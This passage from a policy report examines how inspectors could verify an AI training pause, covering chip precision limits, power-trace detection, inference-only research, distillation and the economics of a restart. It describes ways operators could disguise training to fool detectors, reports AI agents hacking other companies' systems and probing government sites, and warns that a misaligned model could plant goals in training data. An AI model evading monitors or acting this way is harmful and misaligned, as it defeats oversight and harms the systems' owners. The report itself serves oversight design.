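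Mukunoki (2025), in *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic*, multiplied 64-bit matrices without using any 64-bit hardware instructions. Lu, Maeder and colleagues (2026), in *EmuGEMM*, multiplied matrices of complex numbers up to 5.5 times as fast as Nvidia's routine on its Blackwell chips. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) moves 64-bit matrix multiplication to 4-bit units.

Emulation does not suit every simulation. Matsuoka finds that a three-dimensional Fourier transform, which breaks a field into waves, would take five to seven times as long on a B300 as the chip's memory speed alone would require. Calculations on matrices that are mostly zeros currently run better on the 64-bit units. AMD, Nvidia's main rival, also has reservations about how well emulation works in real applications. But the US Department of Energy has named emulation as a fallback for accurate science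 on AI-oriented chips, so inspectors will probably encounter it often.

### What is left of the precision test

Checking which units are busy is no longer a useful test for AI on new chips, because a chip multiplying 8-bit matrices may be running something else.

Switching off the low-precision units still partly works. The table shows how long 5,000 Rubin chips at 40% utilisation would take to reach the draft's 10^24 FLOP cap on new training runs.

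| Lowest precision left on | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 8-bit | 8 hours |
| 16-bit | 35 hours |
| 32-bit | 45 days |
| 64-bit | 175 days |

If only the 64-bit units were on, inspectors would have months to catch a training run on a machine of this size, but about nine days at a site with 100,000 chips. Weather forecasters would also need the 32-bit units, which would speed up illicit training too. Users who emulate 64-bit arithmetic on lower-precision units would no longer be able to do so. A Rubin chip would fall from 200 trillion 64-bit operations a second to 33 trillion, and a B300 would be almost useless for 64-bit work. The switch would also need protection from the owner, because a rival would not trust a software setting that the owner could reverse.

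Emulation should at least make it easier for inspectors to check a simulation by re-running part of it. The remainder multiplications involve no rounding, so they give identical results on different chips, whatever the order of the additions. In the air example, inspectors could take one chip's cube and the surfaces it received from its neighbours, repeat a few steps and compare the result. The rest of the program would still round its numbers, so inspectors would have to keep those operations in the same order or allow small differences. As with inference, a match would not show whether the chips also did other work.

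### Power readings from other kinds of work

The power studies are weaker evidence about simulation than one might think from their accuracy figures. The 25 non-AI workloads that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded on an H200 were very simple. One was an idle chip, and each of the others repeated a single operation, such as sorting numbers, copying memory or calculating a Fourier transform. A few of these operations are also parts of neural networks. A real simulation combines many operations in a repeating cycle and usually runs on many chips.

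Rahman and Tajdari recorded 185 runs of non-AI work, 65 of them scientific, including simulations of bodies that attract one another. Their overall false-alarm rate also covers inference, so the rate for simulations alone may be higher or lower. They also disguised training as other work, including Fourier transforms. In that round of disguises, a detector given only examples of undisguised work caught between 0% and 91% of the training, depending on the disguise. A detector given examples of other disguises caught at least 80%. Neither study lists emulated 64-bit work, which uses the same chip units as training, among its tests.

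A large simulation can also have the same rhythm as training, because its chips calculate, exchange data and wait for the slowest before starting the next step. Kimpson and colleagues generated power traces for a non-AI program with this cycle by smoothing the transitions in a training trace. All three classifiers they tried labelled every trace as training, which was almost inevitable given how the traces were made. They are still right that no power meter can distinguish two programs that draw the same power at the same times.

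Nobody knows how many real simulations would be mistaken for training. The detector that Kimpson and colleagues designed for a building meter detects cycles that repeat between 0.3 and 1.7 times a second. The air simulation takes about 40 steps a second, which is too fast to set it off, but a program that takes longer steps or saves its results every second could. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that inspectors keep a list of harmless rhythms for each site, but an operator who knew the list could adjust a training run to match one of them.

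Computer scientists were recognising supercomputer jobs long before anyone proposed a training pause. Copos and Peisert put one power sensor on a rack of 36 machines at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and ran 12 programs that imitate common scientific work. At best, 97% of the runs they attributed to a program were actually that program's, and they found 95% of its runs. They wanted to catch people misusing supercomputers, as some researchers did in 2014 by mining cryptocurrency on a publicly owned one. But they did not test users who tried to hide what they were running, and the rack had ordinary processors instead of AI chips.

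Other early work also assumed honest users. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) aimed to reduce waste in computing centres. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) reviews classifiers with about 95% accuracy and warns that the results may not apply to the most advanced AI systems in commercial use.

Copos and Peisert also cite studies in which 10 to 50 programs made up 60% to 80% of a supercomputer's work. Kimpson's method of recording permitted work in advance might therefore be practical here too. But research centres have many new or heavily modified programs, which would need closer checks.

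### Science that trains a model

Some scientific work on these machines is AI training. A neural network can learn to forecast the weather from past observations, or to predict a protein's shape from known examples, without simulating the physics. The draft counts this as training. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein model from 2021, was trained with less than 10^22 FLOP and would need no approval. ESM3, EvolutionaryScale's protein model from 2024, was trained with just over 10^24 FLOP and would exceed the cap.

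The draft encourages drug discovery by lifting the restrictions on research but not the limit on training, so a model the size of ESM3 would still need an exemption from the treaty's technical body. Inspectors would also have to approve individual jobs, since one machine may run simulations and train AI on the same day. The German centre, for example, plans to combine ordinary simulation with surrogate models, which are neural networks trained to imitate a slow simulation in less time.

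### Classified supercomputers

El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is the hardest case. The United States built it mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. It has about 44,000 AMD MI300A chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, they could reach 10^24 FLOP in 16 hours and 5 × 10^26 in 11 months. The laboratory will not show foreign inspectors its programs or let them re-run its calculations. It might also refuse to share detailed power readings, because they could reveal when it was working on a particular problem.

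Scher and colleagues would allow lighter checks at sensitive sites, with more automatic monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. They admit that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring, and that different rules for different sites could look unfair and weaken the agreement.

Limiting El Capitan to 64-bit arithmetic would barely affect its simulations, because AMD gave its chips strong 64-bit units, but it would also do little to prevent training. The chips multiply 64-bit matrices at about an eighth of their 16-bit speed, so the time to reach 10^24 FLOP would rise only from 16 hours to about five days. The national security machine at Los Alamos will use Rubin chips, on which the same limit would slow training by a factor of more than 100. But the laboratory would also lose the ability to emulate 64-bit arithmetic with lower-precision operations, so it would probably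 resist the limit.

Governments might instead accept one such machine on each side. El Capitan has about 0.2% of the world's frontier AI chips, and the plan in *AI 2040* would leave almost seven times as many untracked. If the aim is to prevent training runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, an exempt machine of this size is a tolerable risk, especially if other checks are likely to expose an 11-month run. But governments could not enforce a cap of 10^24 FLOP on an exempt machine.

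Each country would still need to know that the other's exempt machine was no larger than agreed. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles offers a precedent. It let inspectors weigh, and sometimes X-ray, large vehicles leaving a former missile factory, but did not let them enter the factory. Inspectors could similarly check deliveries at the gate of a weapons laboratory and count the AI chips going in without seeing the laboratory's work.

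## Could inference alone advance AI during a pause?

Even if inspectors could prove that every chip in a facility runs only approved models, the models' owner might be using them for AI research, such as designing better algorithms and chips or generating training data for a successor. The owner could also use more computing power on each question, which often improves the answers without changing the model.

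The draft treaty's checks on chips focus on training, on the premise that running the models of August 2025 would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expected running models to matter more once they could do much of AI research, because the algorithms the models found could make up for limits on hardware.

### Does the premise still hold?

EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that AI wrote 75% of Google's new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. Code is a poor measure of research, though. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the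 company thinks this overstates the gain in productivity.

Anthropic's research tests are more informative. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Real training would speed up much less, because the result depends on how inefficient the starting code is.

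In another experiment, Claude agents worked on an open safety problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing, less than the price of one H100. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

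Choosing what to do next is still the models' weak point. Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong path and asked models for a better next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. The same judge preferred the models' suggestions about 20% of the time in 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well.

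Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. According to a Chinese news report on it, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy. Claude itself produced these ratings, so they are weaker evidence than an outside count would be.

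### How much faster research has become

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing. In their model, better algorithms produce more capable models, which then help find better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if

(return to research) × (research gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1.

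They set the first term at 1 because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The third term is about 6.5 when capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The second term must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means a model one point higher on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

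Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that AI had quadrupled their output. If that is right, each point raised output by 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9%. The table repeats the calculation for a survey of technical workers by METR, a group that tests AI systems.

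| Speed-up since February 2025 | Where the figure comes from | Gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | METR's survey, low end | 2% |
| 2 times | METR's survey, high end | 4% |
| 4 times | Anthropic's research staff | 9% |
| 9.4 times | What the model requires | 15% |

All three measured figures are people's own estimates, and Anthropic expects its true figure was somewhat below four. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that researchers at the leading companies have reasons to play up AI's contribution, and that progress may now require more automation just to keep its old pace. But the gain per point is probably rising. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

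Falling short of 15% is only partly reassuring, because a training pause breaks this loop anyway. Nobody could use the new algorithms to train a stronger model, so a permitted model would keep finding improvements at roughly its present rate. Even so, several years of research at twice the old speed would produce many improvements to use when the pause ended.

The premise was reasonable for the models of August 2025, but it no longer holds for the strongest models of 2026, which already speed up AI research at the companies that built them. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposed that companies prepare for a threshold, reached when losing its AI agents would harm a developer more than losing half its engineers and researchers. If the fourfold estimate is even roughly right, Anthropic has passed that threshold. People still choose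 the goals, and new ideas still need experiments.

### Better algorithms and chips

Some improvements need no training. OpenAI says its model GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously made several efficiency improvements to the software that serves OpenAI's models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says this cut serving costs by 20%, which means 25% more answers for the same money. A company could make such changes throughout an inference-only pause, but the chip's capacity limits the gains. If software already uses half of that capacity, as in an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a rewrite can at most double its speed.

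Better training methods are harder to develop without training. A model can propose many, but testing them requires training runs. The draft treaty allows unlimited runs below 10^22 FLOP, so a company could have its agents run small experiments continuously. Under a strict inference-only rule, the company would have to test new methods on small clusters outside the monitored facilities or save them untested.

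Cunningham and colleagues show what happens to methods that pay off only in large runs. In their extreme case, capability C depends on the quality of the algorithms A and the training computing T:

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A and T are both 10, so C is 100. If researchers raise A to 100 during a pause while T stays at 10, C remains 100. When the pause ends and T rises to 100, C rises to 10,000, ten times the 1,000 it would have reached without the saved algorithms.

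Real algorithms are less extreme, and a method that nobody has tried at full size may fail. Researchers may also have found so many methods that suit large runs because their employers wanted large runs. During a pause, anyone limited to small runs would look for methods that work well at that size. Those methods would be worse for the treaty because they would produce stronger models under the existing caps.

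A company could use existing AI models to finish chip designs during a pause and save them for later. Willison notes that the Chinese model Kimi K3 has designed a chip to run a very small model built like itself. Making such chips would require a factory, but no training run. The draft bans designing more efficient AI chips and puts inspectors in the factories. The inspections are probably more dependable than the ban, because a design is only a file and is easy to hide.

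### Data for a successor

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. In July 2026, 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, signed an open letter that describes it as a widely used technique. Only the last step requires training, so a company could spend a whole pause preparing the data.

Inference could quickly produce enough text to train a large model. At 2,000 tokens a second per chip, the rate in Cankaya and colleagues' example, a facility with 100,000 chips could generate 15 trillion tokens in 21 hours, as much text as Meta used to train Llama 3 70B. If the company saved only 1% of the output, it would collect that much in about three months, and the text would fill 60 terabytes.

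A successor trained on the old model's ordinary answers would mostly imitate it, so the valuable data would be correct answers to problems that the old model usually gets wrong. If the old model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts and a program can check the answers, 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of finding at least one correct answer. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, one chip could make those attempts in about four hours. Using 1% of its capacity, the same facility could collect solutions to more than 5,000 such problems a day, or about 20 billion tokens of worked solutions in a year.

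Fine-tuning Llama 3 70B on all of them would take

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^9) = 8.4 × 10^21 FLOP,

which is just below the level at which the draft treaty requires approval. An inference-only rule would at least stop this last step. The draft would let it through, although the computing that went into the data was far greater than the computing in the training run. Inspectors who approve small training runs should therefore ask where the data came from and how much inference it took to make.

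A company could also save the problems, along with the programs that check the answers. Developers use such sets, called environments, for reinforcement learning, and Cunningham and colleagues think AI systems could help design them. But reinforcement learning could not continue past its first round, because nobody could update the model during the pause. Training a successor from scratch on trillions of saved tokens would also require a banned training run.

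Saved data can also pass faults on to later models. Clymer and colleagues warn that a misaligned model could plant dangerous knowledge or goals in the training data it writes. After a pause meant to give safety researchers time, companies could end up training new models on years of text from models that nobody fully understood.

### More computing for each question

A model that writes out a longer chain of reasoning, or makes several attempts and picks the best, usually gets more questions right. OpenAI says the smaller models in its GPT-5.6 family can often match its earlier flagships, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, when given more computation per question. The smaller models are also newer, so better training explains part of this. Scher and colleagues cite gains from extra computation per question as an early sign that AI may come to depend less on large training runs, which would weaken their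 treaty.

Cunningham and colleagues offer a rough way to convert between a better model and more inference. They treat the research that AI can do as C^γ × K, where K is the amount of inference computing and C is the exponential of the model's score on the capabilities index. Estimates from 2023 imply that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. To match the 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8 without changing the model, a company would need

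e^(16 × 0.15) ≈ 11 to e^(16 × 0.3) ≈ 120

times as much inference computing.

A pause would free some of that computing. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company under no limits, customers' requests take 21% of the computing and work on new capabilities takes 64%. If the company moved all the computing for new capabilities to inference, it would have four times as much for inference as before. By the same formula, this would add 5 to 9 points, a third to a half of that 16-point gain. The estimates of γ are old and the formula is crude, since no amount of extra computing helps with a problem that the model can never solve. Still, governments should expect the best AI in use to improve somewhat in the first months of a pause, even if no one violates it.

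The gain would then level off unless companies got more chips or more efficient software. Inference would also leave the weights unchanged, so a company would have no stronger model when training resumed. It would still have the model's answers, including any new algorithms and worked solutions.

### Separating customers from the company

AI companies are the users most likely to turn a permitted model into a better one, because they have the training code, the staff and the unpublished methods. So one remedy is to let customers keep using the models while restricting how a company uses its own. California already requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use (*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, 2026), but that requirement does not itself restrict internal use.

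The logs that Dean and Larsen propose would record the account behind each request and whether the output later goes into training. They would also link each internal agent to the research jobs it starts, so an inspector could follow an agent from a conversation to an experiment. A company could avoid this by buying inference from another provider, because its own logs would not record that use. Dean and Larsen count outside computing among the loopholes that worry them most, partly because companies can start using it without intending to deceive anyone. They want companies to state publicly that they are not using it, so that any company that did would at least have to lie.

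Customers can do AI research too. A rival developer could also buy millions of worked solutions for distillation through an ordinary account. Anthropic's chief executive has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Such large purchases should be easier to notice than research because they take so many requests.

### Capping internal use

A cap on internal computing slows research by a smaller proportion than it cuts computing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that the pace of progress at a given level of capability grows with the square root of research computing, so quadrupling the computing only doubles the pace. On that assumption, Dean and Larsen's cut from 66% to 20% would leave research at 55% of its former speed. To slow research to a tenth of its former speed, a company would have to cut its research computing to a hundredth of its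 former level.

This is an argument for a very low cap on internal use during a pause. Companies need some internal use to test models for dangerous behaviour and keep their services secure, but those jobs could have separate allowances. Even a very low cap would limit the number of research projects without ruling out any particular one. For example, the agents that outperformed two researchers on the supervision problem used only $18,000 of computing.

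### Limiting unattended work

AI Frontiers would limit how long agents may work alone and bar them from starting training runs or releasing models by themselves. The supervision experiment gives a rough idea of how much human time a time limit would require. If a person had to check each agent after every hour of work, the 800 hours would have required 800 checks. At five minutes each, the checks would have taken 67 hours, not much less than the two researchers spent doing the problem by hand, so a limit like this would remove most of the advantage of using agents.

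Human review would limit AI progress from inference only if reviewers properly checked the work. Anthropic says that human code review has already become a bottleneck, so reviewers would be under pressure to approve work they had barely read. In 2024 an international group of scientists proposed that no AI system should improve itself or another system without explicit human approval and help. Clymer and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what meaningful approval would involve.

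The limit should also apply to the combined hours of all the agents on a project. Otherwise a company could avoid it by running 1,000 agents at once for 59 minutes each. Applying the limit to customers would interrupt much harmless work, such as overnight software tests, so it makes more sense for work inside AI companies.

### Screening requests for restricted research

Companies already screen customers' requests for signs that someone is trying to make a biological weapon. They could also screen for AI research that the treaty bans. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether today's screening is comprehensive, and whether it would become less reliable as models improved.

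AI research is probably harder to recognise than weapons work. According to Anthropic, most of the tasks its customers request most often involve coding. A banned experiment would look much like the rest. A request to make some training code run faster, as in Anthropic's own speed test, could come from a student, a hospital or a company planning its next frontier model. If the treaty allows small training runs, many such requests are legal. The screener would have to work out whether the user is applying a known method or inventing a better one.

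The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents, which looks for dangerous actions in general. 凤凰网 reports that one monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, or about 21,000 in total. A second monitor examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to a person. If people spent ten minutes on every flagged transcript, Anthropic would need more than 400 full-time reviewers. Large-scale screening is therefore practical, as long as software makes nearly all the decisions. But these figures don't show how much the monitors miss, which another government would want to know.

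Screening is also harder when violations are rare, because false alarms can far outnumber correct ones. Suppose 100 of a service's ten million daily coding sessions involve banned research. A screener that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one harmless session in 1,000 would produce 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Inspectors could improve on this by reviewing accounts over several weeks, because a research project takes many sessions, while most false alarms should be scattered across accounts. This would expose careless users, but a careful team could split its project among many accounts and describe every step as ordinary engineering.

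Screening also works only where the company running the model can see the requests, so it would not cover people who run downloaded models on their own small clusters.

### The cost to privacy

A screener has to read code to judge whether it contains a new training method. Many business customers pay for zero data retention, which means the AI company does not keep their text. Dean and Larsen's logs would leave out those customers' transcripts, and a developer that wanted to hide its research could ask for the same terms. A government could ban zero data retention, but then inspectors, or anyone who broke into the archive, could read confidential text from hospitals, banks and law firms.

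Software can summarize how a service is used without showing anyone the users' text. Anthropic used a privacy-preserving method to study about 400,000 coding sessions from roughly 235,000 people. Inspectors could use a similar method to learn what share of a service's work involves machine learning, and whether that share is rising. But to stop a particular project, they would have to find out who was running it and read at least part of it.

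A reasonable compromise would be to screen customers lightly, using software that runs during the session and keeps only what it flags. Inspectors would get full access to the AI companies' internal use, since staff have less claim to privacy when they use their employer's models at work. This compromise would still miss a skilled team posing as ordinary customers. Governments that could not accept that risk would have to withdraw the models most useful for research, since weaker models need less monitoring.

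## Would income from inference speed up a later restart?

Customers who pay for inference could affect how a pause ends, even if they never use a model for AI research. AI companies spend the income on more chips, and those orders keep chip factories open, builders at work on data centres and engineers in their jobs. When the pause ends, the companies can use all of this capacity for training. On this view, the more the permitted services earn, the larger the first new training runs will be.

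The worry is a variant of an older objection, that a pause creates an overhang, meaning unused capacity to advance that companies can exploit quickly when the pause ends. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, describes the concern that computers would keep improving during a pause, so companies would skip several steps at the end and go straight to models that use all the new hardware. Researchers would lose the chance to find faults in simpler models first. Nora Belrose opposed pauses partly for this reason. Matthew Barnett expected that a pause with no end date would either collapse, letting companies exploit the overhang, or need increasingly harsh international pressure to sustain it.

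That argument assumes better hardware will be available. But companies now buy the most advanced chips largely to train and run AI, so the rules on permitted uses could affect how many chips exist when a pause ends.

### Who pays for the chips

Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing show that its revenue exceeds its spending on computing and infrastructure. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, which Sacra, a financial research firm, puts at 1.72 times that quarter's spending on computing and infrastructure. The ratio was 2.08 in the second quarter, before Anthropic took on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing.

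That spending includes more than the cost of serving customers, so the payments cover the cost of keeping the permitted services running. After salaries and other costs, Anthropic roughly breaks even, with an operating loss of $1.3 billion for the first nine months. Its net loss was $104 billion, but $94 billion of that came from changes in the paper value of notes and other financing instruments.

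A company that breaks even cannot buy many more chips out of its income. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's cash flow for the first half at $3.9 billion. The company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. Most of the money for its next chips will therefore come from investors, who expect much more income later. During a pause, inference revenue would matter more for keeping those investors than for the cash it brings in.

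Banning inference would remove the best reason to buy chips, but it would not reliably stop the build-up, because the largest buyers have other income. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to $740 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, based on the companies' plans reported in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). Tom's Hardware puts their 2025 total at about $410 billion. Income from advertising, online shopping and office software would continue during a training pause, so these companies could keep buying chips even if nobody paid for AI. A company that expected the pause to last only two years might buy chips and store them.

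Most of what a restart needs would already exist on the first day of the pause. In an example by Dean and Larsen, which uses invented figures, 64% of a company's computing goes to making models more capable and 19% to serving customers. The research chips would be ready for training without any new income. Engineers are harder to keep than chips. Income from inference would pay the people who spread large models over many chips and keep them running, and they could help with a restart. Specialists in pre-training would have little permitted work and might leave for other fields.

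### Five years of chips

How much the income matters depends on what it does to the stock of chips. If the stock changes by a rate g each year, then after n years it is

(1 + g)^n

times its original size. The table applies this to the world's 20.2 million frontier chips over a five-year pause. The rates are assumptions. The last column shows the largest training run that a company with 5% of the chips could complete in three months, counting each chip as one H100 at 40% utilisation.

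| During the pause | Assumed yearly change | Stock after five years | Chips | Largest three-month run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners keep expanding | +30% | 3.7 times | 75 million | 1.2 × 10^28 |
| Owners only replace worn-out chips | 0 | 1 | 20.2 million | 3.1 × 10^27 |
| Nobody makes new chips and a fifth of the stock fails each year | −20% | 0.33 | 6.6 million | 1.0 × 10^27 |

The company's first run would be 11 times larger in the top row than in the bottom one. Better algorithms saved up during the pause would increase the effect of either run. But even in the bottom row, the company could do a run of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the draft treaty's cap on new models. Five years without new chips would limit the size of the first runs, but a dangerous restart would still be possible.

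The assumed 30% growth may be too low, since the four technology companies' spending rose by up to 80% in a single year. The assumed 20% loss may be too high for chips that are switched off, which probably last longer. If 5% of them failed each year, 77% would still work after five years. A shutdown could therefore leave more working chips for a restart than an inference-only rule that banned replacements.

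Counting chips also understates growth, because new chips are faster. Suppose each year's chips are 30% faster than the last year's, and owners replace a fifth of their stock annually. The number of chips stays the same, but their combined speed slightly more than doubles in five years. Real generations can differ by more than 30%. Nvidia's Rubin is about four times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision and nearly nine times as fast at 8-bit.

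The top and middle rows also lead to very different manufacturing capacity. If the stock grows by 30% each year while a fifth of it wears out, manufacturers have to build new chips equal to half the existing stock. By the fifth year they would be making about 29 million chips a year, compared with four million if they only replaced old ones. A company that wanted to expand after the pause could get its chips about seven times as fast.

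### What frozen models could earn

Income from inference may also fall, since companies would be selling models that no longer improve. Anthropic's third quarter suggests that customers respond quickly to quality. Its revenue grew by about 45% over the second quarter, which Mowshowitz considers slow for the company. He blames a period when its models compared poorly with rivals', and says people disliked several of them while OpenAI's Astra was impressive.

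A pause in one country would create the same problem for all of its AI companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. In a global pause, rivals' models would be frozen too, so a company that was ahead at the start would stay ahead. Companies with equally good models would still have to compete on price. By Sacra's figures, about 11,900 large customers provided 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September, an average of $2.2 million each. A customer spending that much has good reason to switch to a cheaper model of the same quality.

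Whether a company could survive a price war depends on what it costs to serve customers. If Anthropic's computing were divided as in Dean and Larsen's example, customers' requests and misuse checks would use 25% of it, which would cost 14 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter, which would put the cost at 56 cents. If prices fell by half, the company would still profit comfortably on each request at the first cost but lose money at the second. Sacra warns that the ratio of revenue to computing costs does not settle the question.

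If prices fell, companies might earn less from each chip but still need more chips, because people use more of a service when it becomes cheaper. More efficient software would have a similar effect if it let companies cut prices further. A price war would therefore be more likely to weaken companies' finances than to reduce the number of chips.

Investors would probably lose confidence before customers did. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic could justify a valuation of $965 billion only if it earned $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, which is 10 to 13 times its revenue in the year to September 2026. The company listed in November at a much higher valuation. Mowshowitz reads its filing as a plan to use AI to build better AI, with a warning that the company will lose to rivals if it fails to do so. A training pause would rule out that plan. Existing models might still find many new users,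 but investors who had paid for rapid progress would be much less willing to fund new chips. For companies that depend on outside money, this is the weakest part of the argument that inference income would speed up a restart.

### Debts on idle chips

The same investors would also want the pause to end, and so would the companies' creditors. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, describes Anthropic as a thriving business with a "$441 billion asterisk". Mowshowitz puts its commitments for computing alone at roughly $800 billion, which is nearly 12 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Anthropic agreed to these contracts expecting to grow, and without inference it would have to meet them with no product to sell.

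Idle chips also lose value. Replacing the world's frontier chips would cost over $600 billion, so if they lost a fifth of their value in the first year, their owners would lose at least $120 billion. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Banks, builders and pension funds would share these costs, and they could press governments to lift the pause whether or not anyone had made AI safer.

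Inference income would ease this pressure, but it would also give companies the means for a larger restart. Which effect matters more depends on how long the pause lasts. Bills start arriving immediately, while the chip stock takes time to grow. At 30% a year, the stock would be 1.7 times its original size after two years and almost 14 times after ten, by which time companies would have paid off or renegotiated many of their contracts. Banning inference to prevent an overhang would therefore do more harm than good in a short pause. For a long pause, governments could allow inference but limit new chips from the beginning, before companies had built factories that depended on rising orders.

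### Selling without training: the halts of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently sold AI services while some of their training was stopped. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release. The company had just learned that its agents had broken into other companies' systems, and it thought that Astra, then unreleased, might be dangerously good at hacking. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August, while smaller training runs and tests continued.

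*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that work on products for customers also continued. According to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), OpenAI shifted some resources towards safety. OpenAI complained of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not mention lost sales. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks.

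OpenAI paused training again in September. It promised to resume only when confident in its additional safeguards, and expected to have to "hit pause" again in future (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company restarted reinforcement learning and its own use of its frontier models on October 1, less than a week after the announcement.

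The halts show that a company can keep its business going for a few weeks while its most advanced training is stopped. They also show how quickly training can restart when the chips, staff and software are still in place. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) predicted that the summer halt would delay Astra's release. Yet Mowshowitz counts Astra among the reasons for Anthropic's weak third quarter, so Astra was competing for customers before the end of September.

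The companies used the time to improve their safeguards, but three weeks after the October restart, outside testers at METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. A government supervising the end of a longer pause would want such tests before training resumed.

These episodes are much weaker evidence about a pause of several years. They were too short for companies to accumulate many chips, and OpenAI kept its training staff because it expected to need them soon. OpenAI also chose when to stop and when to resume. Axios notes that Anthropic had dropped, in February, an earlier commitment to pause, and Mowshowitz concludes from the company's filing that it will not slow down alone. Governments were not about to make the companies stop either. In September, Donald Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information on AI dangers, but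 Condon reports that Trump later told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Nuclear testing is a longer and more useful example of a country stopping a dangerous activity and paying to keep the ability to resume it.

### How the United States stayed ready to test nuclear weapons

The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992 but kept funding its weapons laboratories, which used simulations and experiments without nuclear explosions to check that old warheads still worked. In 1995, when President Clinton backed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, he said the United States would take part only if it kept supporting the laboratories and kept a basic ability to resume testing. The spending helped persuade people who would otherwise have opposed a ban.

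The usual target is to be able to carry out a fully instrumented nuclear test within 24 to 36 months. In its plan for the 2018 fiscal year, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the laboratories, estimated six to ten months for a simple test with some of the normal procedures waived, and five years for a test to develop a new capability. Preparation takes this long because it involves readying a site and instruments and replacing experienced staff who have retired.

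A pause that allows inference could leave AI companies much closer to restarting training than one that shuts the chips down. They would already have running chips, staff who use those chips every day, and paying customers. If inspectors had removed the fast network between chips, reinstalling it might take a few weeks or months. Customers would pay to maintain this readiness, so governments would not have to fund it.

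But the nuclear example also weakens the argument that staying ready must lead to expansion. The American stockpile fell from more than 13,000 warheads in 1992 to fewer than 4,000 in 2023, while the laboratories kept receiving money and building faster supercomputers. The government could support expertise while cutting weapons because it controlled both. AI companies control their own chip orders, so a government that wanted a similar result would have to limit those orders by law.

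### Limiting new chips

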